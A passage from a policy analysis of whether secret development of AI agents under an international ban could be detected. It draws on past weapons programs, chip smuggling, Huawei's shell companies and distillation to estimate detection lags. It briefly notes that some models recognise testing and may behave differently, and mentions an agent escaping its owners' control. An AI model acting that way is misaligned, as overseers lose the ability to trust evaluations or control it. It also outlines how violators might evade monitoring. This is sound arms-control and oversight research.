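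Scher cites this result and concludes that such clusters are effectively undetectable, because no known method could reliably find all of them. The conclusion seems right, but the result overstates what a violator could do with eight chips. Barnett counted only published experiments, and researchers may have run many failed ones first. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers have to retest the promising ones at larger scale. The amount of hardware used to develop new improvements has also roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, which is still well below the clusters of 10,000 that satellites can mostly find.

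Barnett also left out post-training, in which developers teach a model already trained on a huge amount of text to follow instructions, use other software or solve long problems by trial and error. Much of the work of turning a model into an agent happens at this stage. Post-training has usually taken far less computing than pretraining, although developers have been devoting more to it.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the difference matters. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, its length in seconds is the total number of operations divided by 0.4 × 10^15 and by the number of chips. By Barnett's figures, the leading models of 2025 took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. One available yardstick for post-training is the limit of 10^23 operations in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation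 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

| Work | Time on 100 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training up to the draft treaty's limit (10^23 operations) | About a month | About 7 hours |
| Training a leading model of 2025 (10^26 operations) | About 80 years | About 10 months |

The drafters proposed the limit of 10^23 as a rule, and building a capable agent might take more or less than that. But the table shows why the two kinds of work differ so much in visibility. A violator with a shipping container of chips could do substantial work on an existing model in weeks but could not train a leading model in a lifetime.

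This would make a rule that allows tools and forbids agents hard to enforce. Training a large model, the step that agencies can see, would be legal. A violator could then turn a permitted model into an agent on a cluster too small to notice. A ban on large training runs would be easier to enforce because it would cover the visible step.

Large training runs may also become harder to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) predicts that a state will be able to pool chips across many separate sites, so that 20 clusters of 5,000 H100s could do the work of one cluster of 100,000. Each small cluster would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A government could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than a single large cluster. But more sites would need more builders, technicians and guards, any of whom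 might reveal the project.

### Chips as a special material

Nuclear inspectors can take samples that reveal enrichment, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives another example: under a treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors told missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. An expert can repeat such a measurement and check it against an agreed standard. No comparable instrument shows whether a chip has been training an agent. The same chip can do forbidden or permitted work, and it will look the same after either.

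Governments watch nuclear material closely because the later steps in building a weapon are hard to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large plants or produces detectable emissions, but a state can assemble the weapon itself in small laboratories. In AI, training a large model resembles producing the material, and turning it into an agent resembles assembling the weapon. The nuclear system works fairly well because inspectors account for the material. If a rule let companies train and keep strong models, the equivalent of bomb material would be widely held.

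Chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors. Only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter. By contrast, Iraq bought unreported uranium from three countries, and a biological weapons program can grow its material from a small seed culture.

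Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. They also think that nobody could secretly build a factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If they are right, a state that had not hidden chips before an agreement would struggle to collect many afterwards, although smuggling would remain possible. Tracking new chips would not account for the millions that companies have already sold, and a violator might need only a hundred.

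The comparison with Libya is therefore less encouraging than it first appears. Libya had to buy nearly everything, and its suppliers knew what the equipment was for. The North Koreans who worked with Syria also knew they were helping to build a reactor. A chip maker usually knows only who bought the chips. Its sales records could show that a state has more computing than it admits, but a source inside the company could not say whether the buyer was developing agents. Intelligence agencies had the same problem working out what Iraq's equipment purchases were for.

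### Biopreparat or a reactor?

A covert project to build agents looks more like Biopreparat's factories than Syria's reactor. The reactor had no plausible civilian use, so agencies could infer its purpose once they knew what the building was. Identifying a Biopreparat factory didn't show whether it was making weapons, because the factories also had civilian uses. An agent project would use the same chips, buildings and staff as permitted projects, such as a translation tool, and a company could run both at one site.

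Daley places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster is easy to observe because it needs power, cooling and rare parts. But the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the military, so observing it does not reveal its purpose. Measurements from outside the chips add little. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that a cluster's power use may reveal whether it is training a model or running a finished one. But enforcing a rule about agents would require separating forbidden kinds of training from permitted ones, and they judge such measurements too coarse for that.

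The best argument against the comparison with Biopreparat is that agent development produces much better evidence for anyone who gets inside the program. The treaty on biological weapons allowed defensive research, so the same anthrax culture could be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intended. An agent differs from a tool in what it does, so an inspector with a copy of the system could give it a long task and watch whether it makes plans, uses other software and recovers from setbacks. The developers would also have code, training data and records of experiments, which would probably describe the goal in plain language. Scher notes that research is hard enough that people benefit from writing down what they tried. One stolen folder might settle the question, as the photographs from a Syrian official's computer did.

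This argument is strong for a company that has agreed to inspections. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Nobody could have checked a Soviet vaccine factory so thoroughly without stopping its work. But the method fails if the company withholds some of its code. Testing the models can also be misleading, because some of them recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently.

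The argument also assumes a clear line between tools and agents, but the code that turns a tool model into a simple agent may be short, and it leaves the model unchanged. An inspector who found a strong model and no such code would not know whether someone had deleted the code the day before. The closest equivalent in the Soviet program was the civilian factories that could switch to making weapons in days or weeks.

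None of these records would help with a secret state project until an agency had found the project and gotten someone or something inside it. Biopreparat is therefore the better guide to how hard it would be to establish what a known site is for, while the reactor is more useful for judging whether agencies would notice a very large site.

The same division helps to settle a wider disagreement. Some people expect AI to be easier to monitor than biology because it depends on a few chip makers and, at the largest scale, on conspicuous buildings. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, partly because it needs so few chips. The first view is right about a state that had to train a leading model from nothing, which would be easier to catch than one growing anthrax. Scher is right about a state that already had a strong model. It would be harder to catch than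 one enriching uranium, because enrichment still needs a plant, special materials and a large workforce. A rule that allowed tools would leave strong models in many hands, so Scher's view fits it better.

### The people who know

Each person who understands a secret project might defect, talk carelessly or sell information. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists leave out many people who might notice something, such as those who build and maintain the data centers. But even the longest list names far fewer people than the 65,000 in the Soviet biological program or the 27,000 in Iraq's nuclear program.

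A crude calculation suggests how much the size of a project's staff could matter. Iraq's program employed up to 27,000 people for about ten years before a defector apparently exposed the calutrons, or at most 270,000 years of work per useful defector. At that rate, a project with 287 people would run for more than 900 years before a defector exposed it.

Nobody should take that number literally, because most people in the Iraqi and Soviet programs knew little about the whole effort, and few could easily reach a foreign agency. A larger share of a small AI team would understand what they were building, since they would have to test it. The number of people who know the purpose is therefore a better guide than the total staff, and on that measure AI projects may not be much smaller than the weapons programs. Their leaders could still choose a few trusted people and watch them closely, which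 Baker and colleagues regard as a serious weakness of any method that relies on insiders.

Leaders may also overestimate how well they have kept a secret. In 1944 the official history of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, said that prompt action had stopped any substantial information from getting out. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* points out that this was wrong, because spies had gotten through.

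An agency can search without waiting for a defector by starting from the people able to do the work and looking for those who have dropped out of sight or taken unusual jobs. Scher reports estimates of the number of relevant researchers that range from thousands (only the technical staff of the leading AI companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer and chip company employee), and considers tens of thousands reasonable. An agency could track that many people, though not closely. A ban would also deter many of them. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies poorly to a state project, whose government would protect its staff.

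All of this changes if AI systems do the research themselves. Leading companies are already automating parts of it, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need computing power and a capable model but very few experts. The list of people worth watching would be much less useful, because AI systems have no family abroad, do not seek asylum and can run as copies in many places at once.

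Scher also sees an advantage for inspectors, since governments can monitor AI systems much more intrusively than people without raising the same legal and moral objections. But they can monitor only the systems on computers they know about. Baker and colleagues add that a covert project would still involve some people, including its leaders and building maintenance staff. They also suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove that training, but the person who did the work would know why it was being removed.

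Automation may make past weapons programs a weaker guide even to future weapons programs. Allison and Herzog warn that AI could replace some of the skilled staff that a nuclear program has always needed. Scientists and engineers exposed Biopreparat and probably Iraq's calutrons, and a future program might employ fewer people who could expose it.

### Tests and copies

Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion, but a developer can test an agent on simulated tasks inside the data center where it was built, and nobody outside will notice. The first visible sign may be the effects of the agent's use, such as a sudden run of scientific results or an unusually capable cyberattack. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator could delay even these signs by using the agent only internally, for example to do more AI research.

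Accidents may do more than tests to expose covert agent development. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk gave American agencies their first firm evidence of a Soviet violation, and an agent that escaped its owners' control could expose a secret project in a similar way. But investigators would first have to work out who had built the agent, and they would not have a line of victims downwind of the site to help them trace it, as there was at Sverdlovsk.

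A larger difference is that AI models can be copied. Libya had centrifuge designs but was still far from a working plant. But a finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that works as well for a thief as for its developer, given suitable chips. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping weights from foreign governments would require unprecedented security. A state that steals a strong model, or downloads one that its developer has released, skips the large training run, which is when intelligence agencies would have had the best chance of noticing its program.

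Late detection is therefore a bigger problem in AI. Israel found Syria's reactor a few months before it could start and destroyed it with one air raid. If an agency found a secret AI agent after training had finished, its government could close the data center and still not know how many copies existed elsewhere. Daley makes the same point about training runs in general, arguing that an agency that detects one only after someone has copied the model learns about it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

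Copying helps the agencies in one way, because a spy could smuggle out a model or the code that runs it, which was not possible with Syria's reactor. Analysts could then examine the model or code directly, which would be better evidence than agencies had in any of the five weapons cases before inspectors arrived.

### What inspectors could demand

AI inspectors would start with fewer rights than the IAEA had in Iraq before 1991. The IAEA had a list of the nuclear material Iraq had declared and regular access to that material. No state has promised to declare its AI chips to foreigners or to let foreign inspectors in to count the chips.

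Future inspection rights could be strong. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bring any cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring. The United States already does something similar with its own nuclear industry, and government inspectors have worked full time at every power plant since 1978. If states accepted such rules for AI, a company would find it much harder to hide forbidden work inside a declared data center than Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

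Governments may not accept AI inspections, because these threaten more secrets than nuclear inspections do. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors can do their job without seeing much of the valuable research, whereas AI inspectors may need some access to source code, chips or the models themselves. A government might fear that inspectors would learn how quickly it could expand its computing, or which sites its intelligence services use. Daley thinks better technology could make this worse. Software that can detect violations from a small amount of data can also extract secrets from it, so the inspected state will want to share less, and the other side will then demand more access.

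Such an argument can lead to a narrower treaty, as it did in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States asked for seven. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspections.

Even with broad inspection rights, inspectors would not know where to find a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known data centers and less into finding unknown ones. Baker and colleagues treat inspections of undeclared sites as a supplement to other methods, since inspectors would still need a tip, as they did with Iraq's calutrons.

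Governments would then have to be willing to act on the tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

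## Testing the comparison on what is known of AI so far

The United States has been trying since October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Smugglers and shell companies still got many through, and Chinese developers found ways to copy the abilities of American models. These cases give an early indication of how much AI activity outsiders can detect when someone tries to hide it.

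### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

At first hardly anyone needed to smuggle chips, because Nvidia made slightly weaker versions that complied with the export rules and worked nearly as well. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, officials had expected such chips to take years to develop. They knew of the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the weaker versions until October 2023. By early 2024, large smuggling operations were under way.

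Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips the smugglers moved by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately from each end and combined the results.

On the export side, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing capacity in these allegations. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then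 raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Source of the figure | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
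| Documented allegations | About 282,000 | – |
| Export-side estimate | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chinese-market estimate | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined estimate | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. The two estimates are fairly close, but they are not fully independent, because both draw on some of the same news investigations. An earlier study by another Washington research institute, CNAS (2025), used similar evidence, including 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Its estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

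Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Ordinary errors in customs records could explain some of the gap.

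### The share that investigators saw

Dividing the number of documented chips by the combined median estimate suggests that investigators saw about 43 percent of the smuggling. If the true total was at the top of Epoch AI's range, they saw 18 percent, and if it was at the bottom, they saw nearly all of it.

None of these figures is a measured detection rate. Some of the documented chips may never have reached China, and if only half did, the middle figure drops to about 21 percent. The export-side estimate also assumes a detection rate, so using it to calculate one would be partly circular. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly because investigators catch about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. The Chinese-market estimate avoids the circularity, but it is so uncertain that the share could be anywhere from an eighth to everything.

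The share also depends heavily on the date. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the documented total would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 5 percent of the median. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender exposes their earlier shipments. Investigators can therefore detect a high share of shipments but learn of them late, when the buyer may have been using the chips for a year.

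Government agencies may know much more than the public record shows. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) disclosed that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, about a year after the company was founded. Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The departments published this account only in November 2026. In the Supermicro case, officials had also put shipments on hold long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

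Early suspicions like these are not proof, however. The November statement referred only to crimes that "may have occurred", and the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips are only unaccounted for, as some of Iraq's munitions were. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the chips went to China.

Chip makers have not been a reliable source on smuggling. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still maintained there was no evidence of diversion, while Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told lawmakers it was happening, Quartz reported. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening. Inspections can also fail. CSIS cites a news investigation which found that smugglers, warned of a visit, had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China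 and put them on other machines.

### Huawei's shell companies

In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from the advanced factories of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Huawei responded by ordering through shell companies. TSMC made the main dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor.

The Korea Times reported in October 2024 that a Canadian research firm had found the TSMC dies. The firm, TechInsights, found them by taking one of the processors apart. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei.

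Government officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies and that Huawei now had all of them. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from another American think tank, says the government had "recently learned" of the purchases. It is unclear when the shell companies placed their first order, so the detection lag is unknown. But the discovery came too late to keep the dies from Huawei. A year later, TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in the company's newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

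Two million dies would yield about 750,000 910C processors, since each uses two dies and CSIS's sources said about three-quarters of the processors survive assembly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C runs trained models at about 60 percent of the speed of an H100. At that rate, the 750,000 processors would equal about 450,000 H100s for running models, or two-thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek considered the 910C much less attractive for training.

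Agencies learned of Libya's centrifuges from inside the Khan network, but the public accounts credit no spy with exposing Huawei's purchases. The decisive evidence came from a product that TechInsights obtained and took apart. Outsiders could not do the same with processors that a state kept in a guarded building.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They can also use it to copy a competitor's model. For this they need only access to the competitor's service, so that they can ask the model a great many questions and save the answers.

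OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this. Early DeepSeek models often answered that they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, although a model could also have learned that answer from the many ChatGPT conversations on the internet. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had accused several Chinese companies and the White House had taken up the complaint.

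On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies made a formal finding. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies:

| Company | Period | What it copied, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal and other writing, agentic functions |
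| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies also say the companies hid by buying subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among developers and sending requests through resellers that disguised the customer's identity. When an American provider blocked one route, they say, the companies' software automatically switched to another.

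The advisory is an official claim that two foreign companies were working on "agentic functions", the abilities that a ban on agents would cover. American agencies could know this because the requests went to American companies, whose records were probably the main evidence. A developer who started from a downloaded or stolen model would not have to send such requests.

Outsiders can check little of this, and one detail looks wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. Even if the agencies meant later versions of V3 and R1, neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was out by mid-2025. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as established, but it does not undermine the general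 charge.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson rejected the charge, calling for an end to "unfounded accusations" and crediting China's progress to its own efforts, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry also called the allegations groundless, but it defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). None of the six companies answered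 The Next Web's requests for comment. Because the commerce ministry defends distillation itself, part of the dispute is about whether the conduct was wrong, and better surveillance cannot settle that.

The American companies had suspicions within months, but the formal finding came almost two years after the campaigns began. False alarms are harder to assess. The agencies advise providers to subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer who gets worse answers can't know why, so such mistakes would rarely be discovered.

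### Whether DeepSeek was a surprise

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Soon afterward Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, so investors had evidently not expected such a model. CSIS argues that the low cost fit long-standing trends, and that the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory did the work.

DeepSeek had done little to hide its work, and analysts could have anticipated R1 from public information alone. By mid-2022 its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, a number only four other Chinese companies could match. DeepSeek's founder discussed the goal of artificial general intelligence in interviews, and the company published papers on its earlier models in May and December 2024.

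American intelligence agencies may have predicted DeepSeek's progress in classified reports, or they may have paid the company little attention. The market's reaction does not show which, and without a dated official judgment we cannot count the case as a success or a miss.

The case is more informative about what satellites could have seen. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. A cluster of 2,000 chips would finish that run in about 58 days. CSIS considers DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. A developer willing to stay some months behind the leaders could therefore train a strong model on a cluster much smaller than the 10,000-chip clusters that satellites can mostly detect.

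That figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, and outsiders still disagree about how much computing DeepSeek had. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated 50,000 chips, including 10,000 H100s that China could not legally buy. CSIS notes that V3's design suits the H800's slower connections, which supports DeepSeek's account of that model but does not show that the company had no other chips. Outsiders also disagree about the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of the run. The American agencies call it misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, while CSIS thinks DeepSeek was clear about what the number covered. If experts cannot settle the scale of an open project when they have its papers and model, they would do worse with a secret one.

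### Companies that sell openly

Nobody has yet opened archives or inspected sites that would show what happened in these cases, so the score sheet can record what is publicly known but not whether the agencies were right.

| Line | Chip smuggling | Huawei's dies | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Established | Established | Asserted by three agencies, rejected by China |
| Purpose | Sale in China, final use mostly unknown | Huawei's AI processors | Training competing models |
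| Scale | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents | Over two million dies, according to officials | Billions of tokens, according to the agencies |
| Sites or companies | Two large cases, several small ones | One suspected front company | Six companies |
| Progress | Unknown | Processors in use by 2024 | Finished models on the market |
| Decisive source | Company records and news investigations | A processor taken apart | Probably the American companies' records |
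| Lag | About a year in Megaspeed's case | Unknown | Months to suspicion, almost two years to a formal finding |

All three activities were commercial, which made them easier to find. Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertised them. Huawei put its dies into a product, and the distillers had to use American services. A state building an agent in secret would have no reason to advertise or sell anything, and it could avoid American services by using a model it already had. With similar effort, investigators would therefore probably find a smaller share of secret agent projects than they did of smuggling.

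Governments that feared a secret agent program might try harder, though, and would presumably spend more than the United States now spends on enforcing its chip rules. The Commerce bureau that enforces them has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American dual-use exports. CSIS adds that the intelligence agencies helped a great deal with export controls during the Cold War but have since let that ability decline. It is unclear whether the United States even has a reliable count of China's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the government secretly keeps one.

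More effort would help most against large projects. Even if investigators had traced 99 percent of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, the remaining 6,600 H100-equivalents would be enough for 66 clusters of 100 chips, each large enough for substantial work on an existing model. A Chinese developer would not need smuggled chips for such work, since Chinese companies legally own far more.

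## Working out the chance and the delay of detection

Agencies took about 16 years to identify Biopreparat, 10 for Iraq's calutrons, six for Syria's reactor and three to five for Libya's centrifuges. If Libya counts as four, the average lag is nine years. It drops to about eight if Libya counts as three and Iraq settled on calutrons two years after the bombing of Osirak, which would shorten Iraq's lag by two years. Eight years is therefore slightly generous to the agencies but a reasonable starting point for a forecast.

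### From an average lag to a yearly chance

The simplest model gives a secret program the same chance of discovery in every year that it stays secret. If L is the average lag in years, the chance that an agency finds the program within t years is

P = 1 − exp(−t/L)

The term exp(−t/L) is the chance that the program is still secret after t years. With an L of 8, that chance is 88 percent after one year, so the agency has a 12 percent chance of finding the program by then. After three years, the chance of discovery is 31 percent. The agency would find half of all programs within five and a half years. The average delay is longer because a few programs stay secret for a very long time.

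| Time since the program began | Average lag of 4 years (like Libya) | Average lag of 8 years | Average lag of 16 years (like Biopreparat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 22% | 12% | 6% |
| 3 years | 53% | 31% | 17% |
| 5 years | 71% | 46% | 27% |
| 10 years | 92% | 71% | 46% |

A violator with 100 H100s would need about a month to do as much post-training as the draft treaty allows. If the average detection lag is eight years, an agency has about a 1 percent chance of finding the project in that month. To have an even chance of finding it within a year, an agency would need an average lag of 1.4 years, much shorter than in any of the four cases.

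None of the columns is based on data from AI projects. A state that builds agents from a model it already has would need fewer people, suppliers and buildings than the weapons programs did, so an average detection lag of 8 to 16 years seems more plausible than one of four years. With a lag in that range, the agencies would have a 17 to 31 percent chance of detecting the project within three years. Their chance would probably be higher if the state had to train a leading model from scratch in a hidden data center.

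### Why the yearly chance is probably not constant

A constant rate means agencies are as likely to find a program in its first year as in its tenth. But in Syria, agencies narrowed the search from a country to a region to one building. Each clue made the next one easier to find or interpret, so the chance of discovery rose over time.

A rising detection rate makes early discovery much less likely. If the rate grows in proportion to the program's age and the average lag stays at eight years, the chance of discovery is about 1 percent in the first year and 10 percent within three years, compared with 12 and 31 percent under the constant rate. The chance of discovery within ten years is about 71 percent in both cases.

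The rate could also fall because agencies find the careless programs first. In an invented example, a quarter of secret projects are easy to find, with an average lag of two years, and the rest are hard to find, with an average lag of 16 years. Agencies find 14 percent of all the projects in the first year. After three years, 92 percent of the projects still secret are the hard ones, and agencies find only 9 percent of all the remaining projects in the next year.

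AI projects might follow either pattern. A state that diverts chips from its known data centers is probably most exposed while it is moving them, before the forbidden work starts. If nobody notices the missing chips, a small project may produce few new clues afterwards. A project that keeps growing would leave more traces each year.

Chance events also affect detection. Anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk because a filter was missing, and inspectors got into Tarmiya because Iraq had lost a war. Neither event became more likely as the program got older.

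The four lags do not show which pattern is right. None was shorter than three years, which is weak evidence of a rising rate. But if the rate were constant and the average lag were eight years, all four lags would exceed three years about 22 percent of the time.

### How little four cases can establish

If the four programs were a random sample and the discovery rate were constant, the usual 95 percent interval for the average lag would run from about 4 to 33 years. The chance of discovery within three years could be anywhere from 9 to 52 percent.

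The true uncertainty is larger, because these are famous cases rather than a random sample, and programs that nobody found are missing. Assuming a constant rate of detection, the best estimate of the average lag is the total number of years that all the programs stayed secret, divided by the number of discoveries. The four known lags add up to 36 years, so the estimate is nine years. If a fifth program stayed secret for 20 years and nobody ever found it, the total is 56 years, still with four discoveries, and the estimate rises to 14 years.

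The agencies' record of four out of four in judging existence is also weak evidence. Agencies that could identify only half of such programs would get all four right about 6 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for their true success rate runs from 40 to 100 percent.

The five cases are almost no help in estimating how often agencies raise false alarms. Only one of the five, Iraq in 2002, had no active program, and the agencies wrongly concluded that it did. A useful estimate would require many countries without programs, including those that agencies watched and correctly dismissed. The closest figure is the 8 percent false alarm rate in Miller's later estimates, but it concerns governments' intentions rather than particular sites.

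### Six years of AI progress

The reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 was the same kind that Syria had started building in 2001. The six-year lag was dangerous because construction advanced, but the technology hardly changed in that time, whereas AI changes much faster.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled human, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then fits a curve that relates this time to an AI system's chance of success. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour time horizon means that the system has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human two hours. AI systems usually finish such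 tasks several times faster than humans, so it does not mean that the system works for two hours by itself.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. Over six years, the delay in detecting Syria's reactor, they would double 20 times and grow by a factor of about a million. A system that started with a one-hour time horizon would end with one of more than 500 working years. This is not a forecast, since no one knows whether the trend will last that long. But it shows that an agency's knowledge of an AI project would be of little use after a delay that was tolerable for a reactor.

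The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long human experts take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so there would be 18 to 22 doublings in six years. The time horizons were less reliable, and one plausible systematic error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

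Counting doublings can still mislead, because some doublings are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The problem mainly affects the early part of the trend, since difficulty rose fairly steadily with length among the longer tasks.

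Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons projected from METR-style measurements were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR makes a similar point, noting that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's pace, AI performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon has grown more slowly than the projections. But even if the true doubling time were twice METR's, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in six years.

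The better objection is that METR tracks public models from companies that can buy as many chips as they can afford. A secret project under a ban would have far fewer chips and could no longer copy new methods from legal competitors. It would probably progress much more slowly, so 20 doublings is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate. This slower pace would help only if the ban also stopped progress elsewhere. A rule that allowed tools would let companies keep improving the models that a violator could start from.

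### What an alarm would mean

Suppose an agency reports that a company is secretly developing agents. The chance that the report is right depends on how common such projects are, as well as on how good the agency is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

Chance of a real program after an alarm = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

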